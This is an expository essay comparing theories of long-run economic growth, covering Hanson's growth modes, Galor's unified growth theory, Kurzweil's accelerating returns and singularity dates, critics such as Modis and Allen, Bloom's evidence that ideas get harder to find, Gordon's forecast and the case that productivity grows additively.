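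Without an explanation of what caused the last two switches, there is little reason to expect the next one to resemble them. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* makes this objection but still accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. Hanson is cautious too, and writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century in the abstract of a later version of the paper.

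### Why an economy might switch

Unified growth theory offers mechanisms for the shift between growth regimes. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) gives the simplest one (Gary Hansen is not Robin Hanson). In its model, people can produce the same good in two ways. The first needs land, as a family farm does, and the second does not. Both improve at a steady rate, but at first the landless method is too unproductive for anyone to use, and population growth cancels out the gains in farming.

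Suppose a workshop could at first pay only a tenth of what people earn from farming, and that technical progress raises this amount by 1 percent a year while farm incomes stay at subsistence. For about 230 years nobody opens a workshop. Then workshops become worthwhile, production moves away from land, and population growth no longer lowers incomes as much. Steady technical progress has thus produced an abrupt change in living standards. The model's weakness is that it doesn't explain the progress itself. *Understanding growth in Europe 1700 1870* (2009) says that technology in such models "just happens".

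In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Galor and Weil (1997) explain both the technology and the fall in birth rates. Their model adds schooling to the loop in Kremer's, in which more people produce more ideas. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents when farming methods stay the same for generations, but when methods change quickly, that knowledge goes out of date and the ability to judge unfamiliar techniques becomes more useful. Parents in the model therefore educate their children only once technical change passes a certain pace, and they provide more education as the pace rises. Educated children then speed up technical change further.

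The effect on family size follows from a simple budget of time. Once a family is comfortably above subsistence, parents spend a fixed share γ of their time on children:

children per adult = γ / (basic time per child + extra time for education)

If γ is 20 percent and an uneducated child takes 10 percent of an adult's time, each adult has two children and the population doubles every generation. If education takes another 10 percent, each adult has one child and the population stays the same. Wages don't appear in the formula, so in this model parents have fewer children because technology is changing fast, not because they are rich. Poorer families, however, must first work long enough to eat, so a higher wage leaves them more time for children.

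These two kinds of behaviour produce three regimes. In the Malthusian regime, technology improves slowly, population growth absorbs the gains, and income per person stays flat. As the population grows, progress eventually becomes fast enough to make some education worthwhile. In the second regime, higher incomes still lead to larger families, so population and income per person rise together. In the third, the demand for education outweighs this effect, families shrink, and most of the growth in output becomes growth in income per person.

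The switch can be abrupt even though its causes build up slowly. With a small population, the only stable outcome is slow progress and no schooling. With a medium-sized one, fast progress with schooling is also stable, but a society that starts without schools stays without them. Once the population is large enough, the outcome without schooling disappears. Galor (2025), in *Unified Growth Theory*, compares this to water in a kettle, which heats steadily but turns to steam only at boiling point.

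European history fits this sequence fairly well. Between 1500 and 1820, population growth absorbed about two thirds of the growth in Western Europe's output. That share fell to 40 percent between 1820 and 1870 and to 20 percent between 1929 and 1990. People born in England and Wales in 1801–05 had an average of 2.3 years of schooling, compared with 9.1 for those born in 1897–1906. Births per thousand women of childbearing age fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. But schooling, wages and women's job opportunities improved together, so we cannot tell from the timing alone which of them made families smaller.

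It is also unclear whether the switch had to come when it did. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, notes that the switch is inevitable in both of these models, then builds another in which the date depends heavily on how well society rewards inventors. In Jones's simulation, the yearly number of new ideas rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BCE and the twentieth century. Population growth multiplies the number by 108, help from earlier discoveries by 4, and better rewards for inventors by 245. Without the twentieth century's improvements in those rewards, the Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later. Jones added these improvements to make the simulation match the population record, so they may include other influences that the model leaves out.

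### More people on better land

All of these theories assume that, before industrialization, better technology increased population, not incomes. Ashraf and Galor tested this across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They measured technology by how long ago people in each country's present territory had taken up farming, because societies that farmed early generally kept a technical lead. They also measured how well the land suited agriculture.

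The data for 1500 cover population density and income per person in the same 31 countries. A 1 percent longer history of farming was associated with 1.34 percent more people per square kilometre, but only 0.16 percent more income per person, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Land that was 1 percent more productive had 0.58 percent more people per square kilometre and 0.04 percent more income per person. The results for the two earlier dates show the same contrast.

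Early farming and dense population might have had a common cause, such as unusually skilled people. To address this, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication in each region in prehistory, which should affect later population only through the date farming began. With this method, the estimated effect on density in the year 1500 rose to 2.08 percent. They had too few income figures to do the same for living standards.

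The income result is therefore the less certain of the two. It is based on 26 to 31 countries, and its margin of error for 1500 includes effects of up to about 0.4 percent. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with better data or larger populations, they found weak statistical evidence of a small positive effect on income in the year 1000. Even the upper figure for 1500 is less than a third of the effect on density, so the Malthusian account holds up well. But Kremer's model makes the same prediction, as Ashraf and Galor point out, so their test cannot show whether growth accelerates continuously or in jumps.

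### Where the predictions differ

Hanson's view and the hyperbolic view disagree about whether growth speeds up within an era. World output rose almost 200-fold during Hanson's farming mode. With Roodman's B of 0.55, its growth rate should have risen about 18-fold over the same period, whereas in Hanson's model it stayed constant. In Kremer's figures, growth was about twice as fast between the year 1 and 1600 as in the ten thousand years before. Hanson's model gives almost exactly the same two averages without any acceleration within an era, because the earlier period is about half hunting and half farming. Kremer and Hanson used much the same population estimates, so the match doesn't confirm the model, but it shows how easily an average taken across a jump can look like gradual acceleration.

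Unified growth theory also makes predictions about families that the hyperbolic equation does not. Falling birth rates break Kremer's loop, but Galor and Weil see them as part of what made modern growth possible, and predict that birth rates will fall first where technology makes education most valuable. Galor extends this to trade. He expects countries that export goods requiring skilled labour to educate their children and have smaller families sooner than countries whose exports require little skill, and cites a study of 223 countries between 1962 and 2019 that found this pattern.

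The hyperbolic view and Hanson's model differ in how much warning people would get before an explosion. In the hyperbolic view, with a B of 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half, so growth should speed up visibly for decades before the explosion. In Hanson's model, growth can be ordinary one year and overwhelming six years later. The steady growth since 1950 is therefore evidence against the hyperbolic view but hardly any evidence against another jump. For the same reason, Hanson's forecast will be difficult to refute before the 2070s.

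## The view that information technology speeds up its own progress

In the hyperbolic account and in unified growth theory, progress speeds up because there are more people, or better educated ones, to have ideas. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil instead attributes the acceleration to tools. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, so each generation of machines makes the next easier to build, regardless of the birth rate. Kurzweil used this idea and a long record of computer prices to derive the best-known dates in the debate: 2029 for AI that matches people and 2045 for the technological singularity.

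### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described two feedback loops that he believes drive every evolutionary process, biological or technological. In the first, the methods that come out of one stage help to create the next, as when engineers use computers to design chips. In the second, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. In his account, the first loop makes growth exponential and the second makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth.

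Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth in any single technology eventually levels off, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat, so that progress follows an S-curve. But he argues that engineers then switch to another method, and the series of S-curves together stays exponential. His evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century, which used five successive methods: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, covers only the fifth method. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

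To turn the trend into dates, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity. He assumed a hundred billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his projection, $1,000 would buy that capacity around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. At one doubling a year, even a hundredfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only six or seven years. Kurzweil also said that hardware alone would not be enough, and he expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods.

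In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as an irreversible transformation of human life, with growth rates that are extreme but "still finite". In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he keeps his earlier dates. He expects AI to pass a demanding Turing test (a conversation in which people can't tell it from a human) by 2029, and people to link their brains to computers in the 2030s. In 2001 he applied the law to all technology, but in the sequel he claims only that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design.

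The 2005 book uses the Human Genome Project to show how badly people judge such growth. Around 1990, biochemists had transcribed one ten-thousandth of the genome in a year, and sceptics thought the whole job would take a century. But if output doubles every year, it reaches 10,000 times the first year's level in 13 or 14 years. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

Kurzweil also makes the much broader claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Adding up ten decades, the first at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, gives roughly this figure. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the total is closer to 15,000 years. Elsewhere he describes twenty years of progress taking fourteen years, and the next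 twenty taking only seven. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess objects that this reasoning soon becomes absurd, and he has a point. Steps that keep halving in length, like the doublings of a hyperbolic curve with a B of 1, would add up to 28 years and make progress infinite by 2028. A rate that doubles every decade never becomes infinite, so Kurzweil's two accounts describe different curves.

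### How the assumptions determine the forecast

The 2001 essay contains a small mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a dollar buys. Leaving out constants, Kurzweil assumes that

V = W

yearly gain in W = V

Better knowledge leads to better computers, which add to knowledge faster. Together, these two relationships imply that W grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth, with B = 0 in the growth equation used earlier.

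To get faster growth, Kurzweil adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially:

yearly gain in W = N × V

The growth rate of W is now N, which rises exponentially, so W follows a double exponential. (The essay's derivation ends with a formula for a slower curve, in which the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, but its assumptions lead to a double exponential.) The acceleration therefore comes from the spending, which the model takes as given. Spending on computers cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever, and if it levelled off, computing power would go back to growing at a constant rate.

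Neither version reaches infinity. But Kurzweil calls the assumption that V equals W conservative, because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better processor design each make a computer faster by some factor. He discussed this mathematics with the roboticist Hans Moravec and with Vinge. Taking his remark about multiplication literally changes the result completely. Suppose that each unit of knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor, so that V = e^W. The relative growth rate of V is then the yearly gain in W, which equals V. The growth rate of computing power is therefore proportional to its size, as the growth rate of population is in the doomsday formula, and B is 1.

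That version cannot be right, because it implies that computing power would have become infinite in 2002. Something that doubles every year has a continuous growth rate of 69 percent, so with a B of 1 the time left is 1/0.69 years, or less than a year and a half.

Milder versions, in which V rises only slightly faster than W, also reach infinity, but later. Kurzweil's own numbers barely support even these. In the formula he fitted to the data, computing power per dollar rose about 500-billion-fold between 1930 and 2000, while its growth rate rose less than 2.5-fold. That corresponds to a B of about 0.03, compared with Roodman's 0.55 for world output.

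The feedback could also be weaker than Kurzweil assumes. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy notes that exponential improvements in the inputs to computer chess produced only linear gains in playing strength. If designing better machines follows the same pattern, machine intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

| Yearly gain in knowledge is proportional to | Forecast |
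|---|---|
| log W | slightly faster than linear |
| W | exponential |
| W × exponentially growing spending | double exponential, but always finite |
| W^(1+B), with B above 0 | infinite at a definite date |
| e^W | infinite at a definite date, and very soon |

All five rows contain the feedback loop that Kurzweil describes. The loop alone therefore doesn't tell us whether to expect a singularity.

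### A chart that points to the present

No statistic measures the overall rate of technical progress, so Kurzweil looked for acceleration in a list of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. His chart plots how long ago each event happened against the number of years until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web.

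The blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, noticed that the line stopped about thirty years short of the present. He extended it in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that it isn't valid to extend a line when time is on a logarithmic axis, and that the chart shows only past acceleration. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that such a line points to a singularity at whatever date someone draws it, so Benjamin Franklin could have made the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

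The dates behind one of Kurzweil's charts show why. The physicist Theodore Modis had compiled them for an article of his own, and lists all 28 in Modis (2012), *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Six of them are enough to see the pattern:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Wait for the next milestone | Wait as a share of the time to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million years | 51% |
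| Modern humans | 106,000 | 70,200 years | 66% |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 years | 43% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 years | 50% |
| Printing press | 539 | 316 years | 59% |
| Radio, electricity, modern physics | 100 | 50 years | 50% |

In 26 of the 27 intervals on the full list, the wait for the next milestone is between 35 and 75 percent of the time that remained until 2000. If that rule continued, infinitely many milestones would have to occur before 2000. Many different histories would also produce this pattern, because anyone who picks a few events from the last century, a few from the thousand years before, and a few from each longer stretch before that will get a fairly straight line.

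Kelly overstates the case slightly, because a list of evenly spaced events would give a level line. The lists do become more crowded towards the present, but Modis points out that people remember recent events better than distant ones, and that this alone could produce the whole pattern. When an acquaintance told him that he should have included Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet", Modis wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

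Kurzweil argues that the trend doesn't depend on his own choice of events, since fifteen lists, from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same acceleration. Modis, who collected the data, is less confident. Only twelve of the lists were independent. One consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another came without dates, so he added them himself. One of the weaker sources was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. The objection about memory would apply even to fifteen independent lists, because everyone who compiled them was looking back from roughly the same date. It is also unclear what the milestones measure, since the combined list includes both the printing press and the asteroid collision that killed the dinosaurs.

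### Modis's two forecasts

Modis tried to make a forecast from the milestones. He assumed that they were all equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one. So if the time between milestones halves, the change per milestone must double. He then fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the change per milestone, and the two described the past almost equally well.

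The exponential and the S-curve gave very different forecasts. On the exponential, the next milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they would have been six days apart, with infinite change less than a year later. On the S-curve, the rate of change had peaked in the mid-1990s, and the next milestones were due in 2033 and 2078. Modis's later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports that none of the first three milestones predicted by the exponential appeared.

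That rules out the runaway trend, which Kurzweil had already said nobody should extrapolate. It supports the S-curve much less strongly, because Modis decides what counts as a milestone. Someone who counted deep learning or large language models would reach a different conclusion, and Modis thinks the milestone of 2033 could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and related fields. Because the S-curve is symmetrical, it also has the odd implication that the universe will end about 15 billion years from now, and 28 dates are weak evidence for that.

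### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in Technology Review in October 2011. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it was a very long way off. They argued that faster hardware is useless without the right software, which could come from a detailed understanding of the brain, some way of duplicating brains, or a design made from scratch. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument step by step.

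Kurzweil's timetable would require brain science to accelerate enormously, but Allen and Greaves expected the opposite. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. They called this the complexity brake. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight without knowing how all the parts work together. In the growth equation, the complexity brake lowers B as knowledge accumulates.

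Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, replied within days, complaining that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He had already made his main argument about the brain's complexity in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006). He held there that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself, because the genome contains the design and amounts to only 30 to 100 million bytes without its many repetitions. He expected researchers to work out the principles of several hundred brain regions within about twenty years.

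The size of the genome limits how much information the design can contain, but people may still need a long time to understand it, since a short set of rules can produce behaviour that is very hard to trace back to the rules. Twenty years have now passed without such an account of the whole brain, so Allen and Greaves were right that the complexity brake would slow neuroscience. But AI developers largely avoided the problem, because they could build large language models such as GPT-4 by training them on huge amounts of text, without first deciphering the brain.

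### Which parts hold up

Kurzweil's mechanism is real, since engineers do use computers to build better computers, but its strength is uncertain. The AI researcher François Chollet accepts that past results feed into new research and that the number of scientists has grown exponentially. But he argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific progress has been linear, because growing difficulty cancels the effect of this feedback.

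The chain of S-curves has also continued. Modis objects that such a chain forms a larger S-curve, which must flatten too. Kurzweil agrees that physics sets a limit but doesn't expect computing to approach it this century. His figures don't show a ceiling yet. He reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005.

That increase is exponential but not double exponential. It works out to one doubling every sixteen months, which is also the figure given in the 2024 book. In 2001, Kurzweil said the doubling time was one year and falling. His 2001 formula implied a 220,000-fold increase over the same period, with a doubling time of about eleven months by the end.

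The difference has little effect on the early dates but a large effect on the later ones. If the formula was right about 2005 and computing power keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy the capacity of one brain in about 2030 instead of 2023, and that of ten billion brains in about 2074 instead of 2049. Better software could make up for some of this delay, but the 2001 model has no separate estimate of how fast software improves.

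When the 2005 book came out, many critics thought 2029 was far too early for human-level AI. With three years to go it looks reasonable, although AI got this far mostly by learning from data, whereas Kurzweil had expected it to come from copying the brain. The 2045 date has much less support. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by then people will have multiplied their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI, while the 2024 book puts the figure in the millions. Both figures depend on connecting the upper layers of the human brain to computers during the 2030s, and falling computer prices are not evidence that surgeons or engineers will be able to do that.

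## The view that ideas get harder to find

Kurzweil measured how fast computers improved, but not how many people it took to improve them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The main account among growth economists is that discoveries get harder to make almost everywhere, and that growth has stayed fairly steady because more and more people look for them. If so, growth will slow once the number of researchers stops rising.

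### The idea production function

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, put this account into an equation in 1995. It is an idea production function, which gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and existing knowledge:

new ideas per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ

R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of knowledge and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how many more ideas come from adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. If it is 0.75, they have only about 1.7 times as many, because some of them are working towards the same discovery. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

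The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Earlier discoveries provide better tools, such as microscopes and computers, which raises φ. But people tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which economists call "fishing out", and this lowers φ. If φ is 0, the two effects cancel, and a researcher has the same number of new ideas a year however much is already known.

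Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows by n percent a year, the top grows by λ × n percent. If knowledge grows by g percent a year, the bottom grows by (1 − φ) × g percent. Setting the two equal gives

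g = λ × n / (1 − φ)

This is the central result of semi-endogenous growth theory, in which lasting growth requires a growing number of researchers. The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is the returns to research effort, r, which also matters for machines that do research. If λ is 1, increasing the number of researchers by 1 percent a year produces annual growth of 1 percent when φ is 0, but only a third of a percent when φ is −2. If the number of researchers stays constant, the long-run growth rate is zero for any φ below 1.

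Growth can take a very long time to settle at these rates. In the table, λ is 1 and technology initially grows by 2 percent a year.

| Researchers | φ | Growth now | After 50 years | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more each year | 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% more each year | 0 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 1% more each year | −2 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
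| Constant number | 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Constant number | 0 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Constant number | −2 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

Zero percent growth in the long run does not mean that progress stops. In the fifth row, technology grows linearly forever.

Kremer's population model uses a version of the same equation, but in his model better technology also increases the population, so R rises with A and growth can accelerate. Romer's 1990 model sets both exponents at 1. The growth rate is then proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling that number should double the growth rate, but this did not happen. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) reports that American research spending has tripled since 1977, while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat.

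Horii (2023) raises a second objection to Romer's assumption in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*. With a constant number of researchers, growth fades if φ is slightly below 1 and reaches infinity if φ is slightly above it, so steady growth depends on φ happening to equal exactly 1. A small deviation would hardly matter in practice, since with φ at 0.99, growth that started at 2 percent would still be 1.96 percent a century later. But estimates of φ for the whole economy are far from 1.

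### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

Bloom and his co-authors define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers produce 2 percent growth a year and it later takes 200 to produce the same 2 percent, research productivity has halved.

Counting researchers directly is difficult, so the study divides spending on research and development (R&D) by the average wage of highly educated workers. If such a worker earns $100,000 a year, a laboratory that spends $10 million a year counts as 100 researchers, even if half the money goes to equipment.

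| Case | Measure of progress | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton, wheat | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | 3 to 10%, depending on the crop |
| Medicines | New types of drug approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% |
| Companies on the stock market | Growth in sales, staff or market value | 1980–2015 | about 10% |
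| The whole US economy | Total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | 5.1% |

Counting new drugs ignores how useful they are, so the study also looked at deaths from cancer and heart disease. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 this had fallen to just over one. Across the whole economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy says the study is famous because the same pattern appears in such different fields.

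Chips and the whole economy look similar in the table, but chips improved far more over the period. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year, so each doubling reduced research productivity by only about 13 percent, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.8. In the whole economy, each doubling of technology reduced research productivity by almost 90 percent, a φ of about −2. Ideas get harder to find unusually slowly in the field Kurzweil chose, which is another reason not to extend its curve to everything else.

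### Is spending a good measure of effort?

R&D budgets pay for more than the progress measured in the table. Seed companies also want resistance to pests, and chip makers want lower power consumption. If these other aims take a growing share of the money, research productivity will seem to fall even when the search for higher yields or denser chips is as productive as ever. Budgets also miss some research, because some companies that patent inventions report no R&D spending.

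The people doing research may also have changed. Fort and her co-authors cite work by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) in which average research productivity falls because research draws in people who are less suited to it. That would be a temporary effect of expanding the profession and would not be evidence of how hard the remaining ideas are to find.

Fort and colleagues tried to separate how research leads to ideas from how ideas lead to growth, which earlier studies had combined. They linked American patents to confidential Census Bureau records on businesses from 1977 to 2021, and used patents as their measure of ideas. They found that patents per dollar of R&D had risen. In the late 1970s, a company that increased its R&D by 10 percent could expect about 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s, it could expect 4.8 percent more.

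Earlier studies had found fewer patents per dollar, and so did this one when limited to publicly traded companies. But those companies' share of patents fell from 63 to 55 percent over the period. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents (novel ones that later patents resembled) fell from 73 to 12 percent. A study confined to large manufacturers would therefore have missed much of the innovation.

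Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was strongest towards the end of the period. That is evidence against the idea that patents became more numerous because standards fell, since lower standards should have weakened the link. There was a decline in the part of growth that a company's own patents did not explain. One possible reason is that companies now learn less from one another.

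Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) describes another study of Census data with broadly similar results, this one on American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. The returns to R&D rose sharply, but the results of R&D also went out of date faster. An invention that makes a rival's product obsolete can be very profitable without adding much to total productivity.

These findings conflict with Bloom's less than the papers' titles suggest, because Bloom's team measures how much each researcher adds to the growth rate, while Fort's measures how many new ideas a dollar buys. Suppose that φ is 0.5 and the stock of knowledge quadruples. Each researcher then has twice as many new ideas a year as before but adds only half as much to the stock in percentage terms, so both teams would be right. Unless the average patent now contains much less of an idea, the patent evidence does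 count against a φ as low as −2, at which each researcher should have far fewer ideas than before.

### Lasting and one-off sources of growth

If ideas get harder to find, and the population has grown slowly, it is not obvious why American income per person kept rising by about 2 percent a year. Charles Jones's answer is that most of this growth came from changes that can happen only once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) divides the 2 percentage points roughly as follows:

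| Source of growth since the 1950s | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of workers doing research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| Larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Growth in the number of people | 0.3 |

The third row reflects the decline of discrimination. In 1960, 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers were white men, and by 2010 the share was 62 percent. Removing such barriers raises output, but this growth ends once the barriers are gone. Years of schooling and the share of workers doing research also have upper limits. Only the source of growth in the last row can continue indefinitely, and only if the population keeps growing. Jones therefore attributes more than 80 percent of recent growth to temporary sources.

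The division depends on the model. Jones calculated, rather than observed, the 0.7 points attributed to a rising share of researchers. He assumed that φ is about −2, so that 1 percent more researchers eventually raise technology by a third of a percent. If φ were higher, population growth would contribute more to growth. The one-off sources may also last a long time yet. China and India together have more than twice as many people as the United States, Europe and Japan, and many people there who could become researchers have never had the chance.

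A shrinking population leads to a much bleaker result, which Jones set out in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Living standards level off while the population falls towards zero. Suppose again that technology is initially growing by 2 percent a year, with λ at 1 and φ at 0, but that the number of researchers now falls by 1 percent a year. Technology starts at 100 and gains 2 in the first year, 1.98 in the second, 1.96 in the third and so on. Even if they continue forever, these gains add up to only 200, so technology approaches 300 but never passes it. With φ at −2, technology never doubles.

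Other growth models usually end in a steady state with a constant or growing population, so this result was an unwelcome addition. But it requires the population to shrink forever, and a few decades of low birth rates cannot establish that it will. If the population eventually stabilised, technology would keep improving, though ever more slowly in percentage terms.

### Gordon's great inventions

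The economist Robert Gordon reaches a similarly gloomy forecast from history instead of an equation. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed daily life in ways that nobody can repeat. An American house in 1870 had no electricity, running water or telephone, and someone had to carry in the fuel and carry out the waste. By 1970 nearly every house was connected to utility and telephone networks. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner, and has not become faster since. Indoor temperatures used to vary with the seasons, but heating and air conditioning made them comfortable all year, which left little room for further improvement.

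Gordon estimates that total factor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, but only about a third as fast between 1970 and 2014. Growth revived briefly from 1994 to 2004, when businesses adopted the internet. He sees computers as a real revolution that affected a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and information. He also expects an ageing population, rising inequality, government debt and the end of rapid gains in schooling to hold back incomes. He forecasts that output per person will grow by 0.8 percent a year from 2015 to 2040.

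Each great invention happens only once, but that was equally true of the steam engine and the railway, and someone in 1870 could have made the same argument without being able to imagine air conditioning. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has a better reply, that Gordon leaves out the effect of technology on science. Telescopes and microscopes made whole fields of research possible, and today's scientists have gene sequencers and enormous computing power. Mokyr expects better tools to outweigh fishing out. But Bloom's estimates show research productivity falling over a period when research tools improved dramatically.

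A delay between invention and growth could also explain part of the slowdown. Gordon himself points out that much of the progress from electricity and the combustion engine came between 1928 and 1950, decades after their invention. Slow growth in the early twenty-first century is therefore compatible with a later surge, though it does not prove that one is coming.

### Straight lines instead of exponentials

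All of this takes a constant percentage rate as the normal state of affairs. In a comment on an early version of Bloom's paper, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why that should be the benchmark. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, answer that it shouldn't. They argue that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. (This Jones is Callum Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.)

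Since 1947, American productivity has risen each year by about 2.5 percent of its 1947 level. After forty years productivity had doubled, so the same gain amounted to only 1.25 percent growth, and after sixty years it amounted to 1 percent. On this view productivity grows linearly (B is −1 in the growth equation used earlier), and the slowdown that Gordon describes after 1970 needs no special explanation.

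To test the idea, the three economists fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the figures for 1947 to 1983 and extended both to 2019. The straight line stayed close to the actual figures, while the exponential curve rose well above them. They then compared the two models more formally, using American data from 1890 to 2022 without the war years of 1942 to 1946. Both models allowed the trend to drift over time, so the exponential one could adapt if growth slowed.

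The Bayesian comparison started with a 90 percent probability that the exponential model was the better one and updated that probability as evidence came in. Each year, both models used the data up to that point to forecast productivity ten years later, assigning a probability to every possible outcome. A model scored higher when it had assigned a high probability to what then happened. The calculation counted only a quarter of each difference in score, so that a few unusual years would not determine the result.

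The additive model's chance stayed near its initial 10 percent until about 1970, then rose to nearly 100 percent and remained there except for a short dip in the 2000s. Its typical error at ten years was 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model, on a scale where productivity in 1890 is 1. The result held when the economists estimated everything with only the data available at the time, and when they allowed the trend to change abruptly.

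Economists also settled on exponentials partly because clear evidence arrived late. In 1957 Robert Solow had figures only for 1909 to 1949, and growth sped up around 1930, which makes a linear trend look exponential. When Callum Jones and colleagues ran their test on those years alone, it barely distinguished the linear model from the exponential one.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. The additive model had smaller errors than the exponential model in 22 of the 23 countries with data from 1950 to 2022, and in the median country its errors were 56 percent as large. The exception is Ireland in the paper's text but Greece in an appendix table. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan also rose in nearly straight lines during their economic miracles. China's figures were inconclusive because its growth changed abruptly around 1980.

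A further test used forecasts by professional economists, who have a reason to predict what they really expect. The paper took forecasts of output per hour from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers and from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has included ten-year forecasts since 1992, and converted them into forecasts of total factor productivity. Both sets fitted the additive model better, apart from some optimistic White House forecasts between 2017 and 2021. From 2010 to 2020 the additive model was more accurate than the forecasters.

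This last test is weaker than the others. At 1 percent growth, a straight line and an exponential differ by only about half a percent after ten years. The forecasters may have noticed the slowdown before it showed up in the exponential model, without believing that growth follows a straight line. The economists say only that a straight line is a useful approximation, and that the data cannot rule out a gentler upward curve.

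When total factor productivity grows additively, incomes rise by a larger amount each year, because companies invest in more equipment as technology improves. A doubling of productivity eventually raises output per hour about 2.8-fold. Income growth in percentage terms still falls towards zero.

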